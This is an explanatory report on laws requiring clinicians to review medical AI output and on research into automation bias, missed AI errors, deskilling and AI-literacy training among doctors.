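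The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, opposed the March version, arguing that it would effectively prohibit AI in patient assessment, care coordination and documentation even when a physician supervised the tool and made the decision. Hospitals feared losing alerts and summaries built into their record systems. After the April rewrite, a coalition that included the hospital group Kaiser Permanente and the records company Epic complained that providers would have to create new audits and paperwork to show independent judgement. The state's chamber of commerce said nobody could tell which outputs counted as a "clinical decision".

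The doctors and nurses agreed that a clinician should decide, but not on whether approving an AI recommendation counts as deciding. Doctors generally use these tools at their own discretion and give most of the orders, so they had reason to see the ban as a limit on their judgement. Nurses more often work under procedures their employer sets, and they feared that managers would use AI to overrule or replace them. The union's president, Sandy Reding, made that argument in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*.

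The amendments ended most of the opposition from doctors and hospitals. World Journal reports that the medical association was neutral on the final law, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records the same position for hospitals. The nurses' union still celebrated the bill's passage, although it no longer explicitly contained the "human in command" standard.

It is unclear whether AB 1979 will stop anything providers do now. Spokespeople for Bonta and the nurses' union gave no example of a current use that it would prohibit, according to World Journal. A July 2026 complaint might test it. The National Union of Healthcare Workers told regulators that Kaiser Permanente used an algorithm, without oversight from a licensed clinician, to recommend a level of care for people seeking mental health treatment. Kaiser did not answer the newspaper's questions about the complaint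 but said that clinicians, not AI, make its care decisions.

A companion bill, AB 2575, would have strengthened the independence duty. It would have prohibited employers from punishing health workers for relying on decision support or declining to rely on it, and allowed workers to complain to the state's labour commissioner. Newsom vetoed it. Holland & Knight report that he considered its "solely based on" standard of proof impractical and thought the commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care. His second objection is fair, but a medical or nursing board could have judged the clinical question. Without specific protection, a nurse who expects trouble for overriding an alert would have to rely on more general employment law, which leaves her less able to disagree than AB 1979 suggests.

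### Laws that require a clinician to check

Texas has the plainest checking duty. SB 1188, in effect since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations drawn from a patient's record. They must review all records created with AI, following the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients that they use AI. A doctor who files an AI-written assessment unread breaks this rule even if the assessment is correct. SB 1188 doesn't specify what reviewers must compare the record with, so a doctor who catches an invented symptom may still miss one that the software left out.

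Illinois's HB 1806, also from 2025, lets therapists use AI for administrative work and for support such as preparing notes, but requires the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes the session. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. It may draft a treatment plan or recommendation only if a licensed professional reviews and approves the draft.

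A similar California bill for psychotherapy, SB 903, would have required licensed professionals to review and approve diagnoses, treatment plans and other therapeutic decisions generated by AI. Opponents argued that it would burden clinicians with constant sign-offs on routine AI activity, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad the same day he signed AB 1979, and invited a narrower version. The opponents' concern is reasonable, because a therapist who must approve everything may give important items no more attention than trivial ones.

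California's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) makes human review of AI-generated patient communications optional. A provider that uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated the communication and instructions for reaching a human. Written messages are exempt if a licensed or certified provider has reviewed them.

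This exemption gives clinics an incentive to review AI drafts, but patients may never learn that AI drafted their doctor's reply. The Assembly health committee described a study of AI-drafted replies to cancer patients, which suggested that doctors may adopt the model's assessment instead of using the draft only to communicate their own. The exemption applies regardless of the review's quality, so a review that changes little would still remove the need for a disclaimer.

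### Insurance denials

Health insurers often decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Under California's SB 1120, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care because it is not medically necessary. If an insurer uses AI in these reviews, the tool must use the patient's own history and circumstances and must not replace a provider's decision. Washington's SB 5395 and Georgia's SB 444 also allow only clinicians to issue denials.

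SB 1120 lets insurers automate approvals. This makes sense because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient untreated. It also reduces the number of cases clinicians must review. These laws require a clinician to make the decision to deny care, but some insurers' reviewers may do little more than sign what the software prepared.

### How the FDA uses the ability to review

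The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. When deciding which software to regulate, it considers whether a doctor could check the software's recommendations, but it doesn't tell doctors how to check AI.

Under a 2016 federal statute, decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, whether about a patient or from other sources such as guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. And it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

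The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets those conditions. To meet the last one, a developer should describe in plain language what the program is for, what data it uses, how its logic works, how well it performed in testing and what its limits are. A program that recommends an antibiotic could show the patient's test results and the guideline it applied, so that a doctor can follow the reasoning herself. A program that gives only a risk score would have more difficulty meeting the condition. The FDA is also more cautious about programs used for urgent decisions, because a doctor who must act at once has no time to examine the basis of the advice.

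The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version it replaced. The FDA had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers no longer have to pad a list with poor alternatives, but a single answer may also make it easier for a doctor to accept it without further thought.

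The condition concerns what the software enables, so an exempt program doesn't become a regulated device if a doctor never opens the explanation. A language model can write a clear, plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it produced the recommendation. A doctor can still judge whether the argument in that explanation is sound, provided she compares it with the patient's record and the guideline.

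### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Article 14 applies to developers of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override its output, and stop it.

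Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the American laws discussed above don't mention. But awareness is a modest goal, because a radiologist can know about automation bias and still overlook a tumour that the software missed.

Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that deploy the systems to follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the systems work, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would therefore break the rule if it assigned oversight to a junior doctor who was not allowed to overrule the software. A separate article covers staff's AI literacy.

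Neither article requires a clinician to check every medical output. EU law does generally require at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as an image of the face. The EU's legislators included no similar rule for diagnoses, perhaps because reviewing every AI-assisted scan twice would take up much of the time the software saves hospitals.

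Hospitals now have more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as triaging emergency patients, and the later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes may fall into neither group, even though clinicians use scribes far more often than many high-risk systems.

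### What professional bodies add

Professional guidance often requires more of individual clinicians than these laws do. Ahpra, the Australian regulator, expects practitioners to check what an AI scribe has written, whereas AB 1979 may not cover a simple scribe.

In May 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, published recommendations on AI, which its delegates adopted that year. The federation holds doctors responsible for responding appropriately to AI advice. A doctor who follows AI advice should be prepared to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The recommendations go further than AB 1979 because they require doctors to use their judgement. They are not law, but medical boards can draw on them when they discipline a doctor.

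The federation also advises doctors who don't follow an AI recommendation to document their reasons. A written reason helps if the patient is later harmed, but it makes disagreeing with the AI slower than agreeing, because doctors who follow the recommendation need a reason without having to write it down. Boards could remove this difference by asking for a short written reason in both cases, at least for decisions that could seriously harm a patient.

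## Do clinicians catch AI errors when they review?

Clinicians catch some AI errors, but in experiments with planted errors they have missed a large share, sometimes most. The closest test of reviewing text is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The doctors came from 13 sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area. Four of the drafts contained either a factual mistake or a potentially harmful omission. The researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed the error before they sent the reply in the simulation.

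In a study of AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages, 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

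*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since 65% to 75% of doctors failed to fix each error, between 20% and 40% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated any edit as proof of careful review would have counted those replies as checked.

The study was small, and the doctors lacked the knowledge of a patient that a family doctor builds up over years. No comparison group wrote replies from scratch, so we can't tell whether the AI drafts led doctors to make more mistakes than they would have made without them.

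In daily practice, doctors can ignore a draft, and they usually do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in real-world pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. If doctors discard the worst drafts, fewer errors will reach patients than the simulation suggests. But they may discard a draft only because it is too long, and the logs don't show whether the replies they sent were correct.

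### How clinicians edit AI scribe notes

Research on ambient scribes has mostly examined what clinicians change in the drafts. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edited most notes before signing. They made the heaviest changes to the assessment and plan, where the doctor sets out the likely diagnosis and what to do next. Clinicians with more complex diagnostic work and more scrutiny from insurers and lawyers reported putting more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details. Some used the scribe only for the sections they considered reliable, which is a form of calibrated trust if those sections are in fact more accurate.

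Many edits correct details that can change a note's clinical meaning. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* lists names, drug doses and details of tests among the frequent corrections. But clinicians also turned paragraphs into bullet points, moved surgical history into its own field and deleted repeated text, all of which can be done without comparing the note with what the patient said.

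These studies can't provide a detection rate, because that requires the number of errors clinicians missed as well as the number they caught. To find the missed errors, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the consultations. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes one kind of error that would be easy to miss. When a scribe mixes up the speakers, a doctor's question can become a symptom the patient reported, but the note reads naturally.

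### Radiologists given wrong advice

Experiments with medical images are easier to score because researchers can choose cases where they know the right answer. In the best-known one (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the research on AI and diagnosis, gives the results.

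| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures only compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from them how the radiologists would have rated the same images without any suggestion.

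More recently, Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 mammogram cases both with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the cases included 14 false negatives, where the AI had missed a cancer, and 14 false positives, where it had flagged something harmless.

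Of the cancers that the AI had missed, which human review was supposed to catch, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less closely, with fewer and shorter fixations. They did worse with AI apparently because they took the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

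Experts may find false alarms easier to resist. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some scans were normal, but the AI had marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers correctly called these scans normal in 63.3% of readings without AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the experts' steady result could be partly luck. Still, it is plausible that experts find it easier to dismiss a mark they can inspect than to notice something nobody has marked.

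Wrong written advice has a similar effect. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors, even though all had trained in AI literacy.

### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one sees. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms, some with deliberately discordant AI advice. When that discordant advice came without an explanation, the study found anchoring in 33.9% of cases and automation bias in 36.1%. The least experienced radiologists were the most susceptible.

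People also anchor on human advice. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell about equally with either label. Much of the problem seems to lie in how people use advice under uncertainty, so a doctor who distrusts computers may still be misled.

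Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully solve this. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their assessments after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating itself, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed as that they trusted it more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI, which made them surer of their opinion without giving them new evidence for it.

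Fluent writing is a common explanation for missed errors, but the evidence for it is much weaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* argues that clinicians may check a note less carefully if it reads like one a clinician wrote. That seems likely, and the high trust in the drafts in Biro's study fits the theory, but Sánchez found no study that tested it directly. A good test would put the same false statement into polished and clumsy versions of a note and compare how often doctors noticed it.

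The evidence on time pressure is also mostly indirect. Sánchez notes that people become less vigilant when they are tired, interrupted or handling a heavy caseload. Reviewing AI output can add to that load. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. Nine extra seconds on each of 200 mammograms would add half an hour to a reader's day. But the cases with many prompts may also have been harder, so the AI may not account for all of the difference.

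A reviewer may also be less careful because someone else has checked, or will check. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at Strasbourg in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They could see the suspicious areas marked by the first reader, either AI or another radiologist, and in half the cases they knew which it was.

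The first readers missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second readers caught 20 of these (38%). Radiologists reading first had found 84% of cancers on average, and second readers should have caught a similar share of the 52 if their misses had been unrelated to the first readers'. Part of the shortfall must arise because a cancer that one expert misses is often hard for anyone to see. But the first reader's identity also mattered, as second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from AI as one from a colleague. Their correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they knew who or what had read first.

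These radiologists seem to have checked a colleague's work less critically than the AI's. Most of the difference came from correcting AI false alarms, so the result provides less evidence about missed cancers. The experiment also didn't test whether people are less careful when they expect a later check, as a doctor might be who assumes that the pharmacist will catch a wrong dose.

Finally, people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have seen this repeatedly in laboratory tasks where people search images for a target. It is a particular concern in screening, where only about six in every 1,000 women have cancer. Clinicians who review a good AI system's output there are looking for two rare things, cancers and the AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues used only ten correct suggestions to build trust, and a doctor who has signed 500 accurate notes has far more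 reason to expect the next one to be accurate. None of the experiments above varied how often the AI was wrong, so the size of this effect in reviews of AI output is unknown.

### Why a better system may not leave proportionally fewer errors

If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves, some of the improvement is lost. In the earlier formula for errors that survive review, *p*(1 − *d*), the error rate *p* and the detection rate *d* both fall. Suppose an old AI scribe gets 10% of notes wrong and doctors catch 70% of the faulty notes, so 3% of all notes have errors that survive review. A new version gets only 2% wrong. If doctors still caught 70% of the faulty notes, that 3% would fall to 0.6%, but if they caught a smaller share, it would fall less.

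| | Wrong before review | Detection rate | Still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 70% | 3.0% |
| New version, equally careful doctors | 2% | 70% | 0.6% |
| New version, less careful doctors | 2% | 40% | 1.2% |

The new version makes a fifth as many errors. But if doctors become less careful and catch only 40% of errors, down from 70%, the number of errors that get past them falls to two-fifths of what it was instead of a fifth.

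A smaller improvement can leave more errors after review than before. If the new version got 6% of notes wrong and detection fell to 40%, 3.6% would still be wrong after review, compared with 3% under the old version. But any version that gets fewer than 3% of notes wrong leaves fewer errors than the old one, even if nobody reviews the notes.

Reviewers who already miss most errors can't get much worse. The doctors in Biro's simulation missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so the share they missed could have risen only by half, to 100%. Halving the number of faulty drafts would therefore have cut surviving errors by at least a quarter, even if the doctors had missed every remaining one. A loss of attention can do much more damage where reviewers catch nearly everything. If they go from missing 5% of errors to missing 20%, four times as many get through.

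Clinicians can also catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less careful. If developers remove the obvious errors, such as a physical examination recorded for a telephone call, the remaining ones will be harder to find. The formula counts all errors equally, so fewer surviving errors could still do patients more harm if they were more serious.

### How planted errors differ from daily practice

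Experiments with planted errors include far more errors than clinicians normally see. In Dratsch's test, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in the eye-tracking study the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. Sánchez therefore treats both as evidence that readers are susceptible to wrong AI output, not as estimates of how much harm it causes in routine screening.

Clinicians see bad advice more often in these experiments than in daily practice, and this high error rate may make them seem better at catching errors than they usually are. Someone who sees several mistakes in an hour may start looking for more, while a doctor whose software is usually right has less reason to look. Clinicians could therefore catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the experiments, even though there are fewer harmful errors overall.

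The net effect of other differences between studies and practice is also unclear. Participants may try less hard because their mistakes can't harm a patient, or harder because they know researchers are watching. They usually don't know the patient, so they can't notice that a draft contradicts something she said last year. Researchers have to plant errors that are clear enough to score, whereas real ones may be more ambiguous.

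Clinicians can't catch some failures by reviewing cases one at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that the clinicians using it had not recognised how poorly it performed. Doctors could dismiss individual false alerts but had no way of counting the cases the model missed.

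### Where clinicians do better with AI

The best evidence that AI can help clinicians despite these problems comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

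Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44% less reading work in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening round misses and doctors diagnose later.

The trial's final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5%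 in both groups.

These results are compatible with the eye-tracking study. Suppose AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in that experiment. Their overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points. If AI also raised their sensitivity on the other 90% by just 3.6 points, the gain would offset the loss. MASAI measured the overall result, which was a gain of 6.7 points. A patient whose cancer the AI missed could still have been better off with readers who had never seen its output.

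MASAI tested one AI system in one country, and it didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Results from other programmes are similar, although they don't come from randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI-assisted double reading, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and about the same share of women in each group had to return for further tests.

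AI can also help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. But a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant difference, and her unit didn't keep the software.

AI help with open-ended diagnosis has been less successful. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

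Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily clinicians can check the output. A box around a possible growth shows the doctor where to look, and she can examine that spot immediately. Checking a suggested diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the rest of the evidence fairly well, including the missed cancers in the eye-tracking study. When the software flags nothing, the doctor can check it only by reading the whole mammogram again.

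### Loss of skill

Reviewers can catch an AI system's errors only if they can still do the task themselves. The main evidence that routine use of AI might weaken this ability comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and then did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

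The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. It is also unclear whether all the patients examined without AI in the later period were randomly assigned to that group, so doctors or clinics may have selected some of them. Sánchez adds that seasonal variation may have affected the results, since each period lasted only three months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead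 to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused a loss of skill.

The change in the share of women probably doesn't explain the fall. Women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one, and doctors in the study found adenomas more often in men, so the later group should have had slightly more colonoscopies with adenomas. The clinical importance of the fall is less certain, because the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, and doctors found six cancers before the software arrived and eight after.

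A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

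| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they used AI was statistically significant. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

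The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors go back to working without AI. That would help a hospital that gives up the software, but not doctors who have to catch its errors, because they still use it every day.

In the closest thing to a replication, a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues that Pedersen and colleagues discuss, doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it. But the doctors may also have improved with practice over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For trainees, the worry is that they never develop the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues,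 2025) instead found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later independent colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual ability could easily account for the result.

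## Does training professionals in AI reduce uncritical reliance?

Trained professionals still follow wrong AI advice, and the few experiments that compare trained and untrained people have had mixed results. Supporters of AI literacy hope that a doctor or lawyer who understands how a language model works will know when to doubt it. Much of the research can't test this, because all the participants in each study had the same training.

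### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The most relevant trial in medicine is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026). It recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 saw error-free advice. Three graders, who did not know which advice a doctor had seen, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

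Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed set was correct. If the six cases were equally difficult and the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the doctors with flawed advice got about 62% right on the three with wrong advice, a drop of nearly 30 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT. Those who didn't couldn't have been misled by its advice, so the drop among the rest was probably larger.

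The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors who have studied AI's limits and are free to ignore it. It can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points on the overall score, or they might have lost 30. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may be the benefit of three more correct recommendations rather than harm from three wrong ones.

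The diagnosis researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague would also have misled the doctors. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports this objection, since the same bad advice misled participants about as much whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The Pakistani trial could have tested the objection directly by including a third group that saw the same errors attributed to a colleague.

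If the objection is right and doctors give too much weight to any confident second opinion, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for the error, but patients are no safer. A doctor might ask a colleague about one difficult case a week and a language model about every patient, and one model can give the same wrong answer in hundreds of hospitals. The objection matters more for what a course should teach, because lessons on how language models generate text may do little to help a doctor who trusts any confident opinion too much.

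### When trained doctors ignore good advice

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial by the same group, which tested whether trained doctors benefit from having a language model. The trial enrolled 60 doctors in Pakistan, 58 of whom completed it. All had training in AI, including language models. Half could use a model as well as conventional resources, while the rest had only conventional resources. Doctors with the model scored 71.4% per case and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case.

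Both groups had the training, so the 27.5-point difference measures how much the model helped trained doctors, not how much the training helped. The paper nevertheless treats the difference as evidence of a critical need for AI education.

Comparing the result with an American trial does not resolve this. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to a model raised the median score by only two points. Training might explain the difference, but so might the doctors' starting scores. The American doctors scored 74% without AI, which left far less room to improve than a starting score of 42.6%.

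In both trials the model alone outscored the doctors who used it, by 11.5 points in Pakistan. The American margin was similar, since *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model scored 16 points higher than doctors without AI. Doctors in both countries must therefore have rejected, overlooked or failed to ask for some correct answers. A course that only made them more suspicious could widen that gap. Calibrated trust requires doctors to accept more good advice as well as less bad advice, and the two Pakistani trials suggest that trained doctors still reject some of the good and accept some of the bad.

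### Can people tell when AI has misled them?

Training might still help if it taught people to notice when AI had misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried an exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

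Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Students whose accuracy changed, whether it rose or fell, felt more influenced by the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. The weakest students gained most, although some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt without AI. Everyone attended the lecture, so this exercise can't show what the lecture added either.

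Unlike the trial by Qazi and colleagues, a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues included a group working without AI. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 111 medical students who had not yet started clinical training answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group had no AI help, another had reliable explanations from a language model, and the third had explanations that sounded authoritative but were wrong. The correct explanations produced no improvement, and the wrong ones made students less accurate than those with no help.

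The students' confidence rose with AI help, and those given misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. This is a problem for any rule that relies on human review, because a doctor who feels sure will not ask a colleague or order another test, as an unsure one might.

Ong and colleagues compare this trial with a more encouraging survey by Xin and colleagues, which followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of hospital rotations. The students used AI tools under the supervision of experienced doctors. The more students used the tools, the higher the AI literacy they later reported, and those with higher literacy reported better critical thinking. Supervision may explain the better result, but so may the fact that the students rated themselves, since a student who had become overconfident would also report better critical thinking.

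Some evidence links greater knowledge of AI to greater overconfidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people using ChatGPT generally overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it more. The researchers compared people who already differed in AI literacy. People who like AI may both learn more about it and trust it more, so the result doesn't show that a course would make people overconfident.

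### Short tutorials and warnings

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) compared trained and untrained people, although they were Estonian pupils in their final year of school. The researchers randomly assigned 36 pupils to read either a short general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how ChatGPT predicts words, showed examples of hallucinations and gave advice on using it. The pupils then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommended answers, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

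| | Longer text (19 pupils) | General introduction (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the increase in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. Over the eight puzzles, pupils who had read the longer text misjudged an average of 3.4 recommendations, compared with 3.0 for the others. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

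The sample is too small to rule out a real benefit. The averages and spreads that Puppart and Aru report give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 27 percentage points in accepted wrong answers to a rise of 13. Reading the longer text took only 4.3 minutes on average, and the researchers excluded five pupils who had finished their text in under 30 seconds. A hospital that emails a tutorial to its staff can't exclude the people who skim it, so the average effect there could be even smaller.

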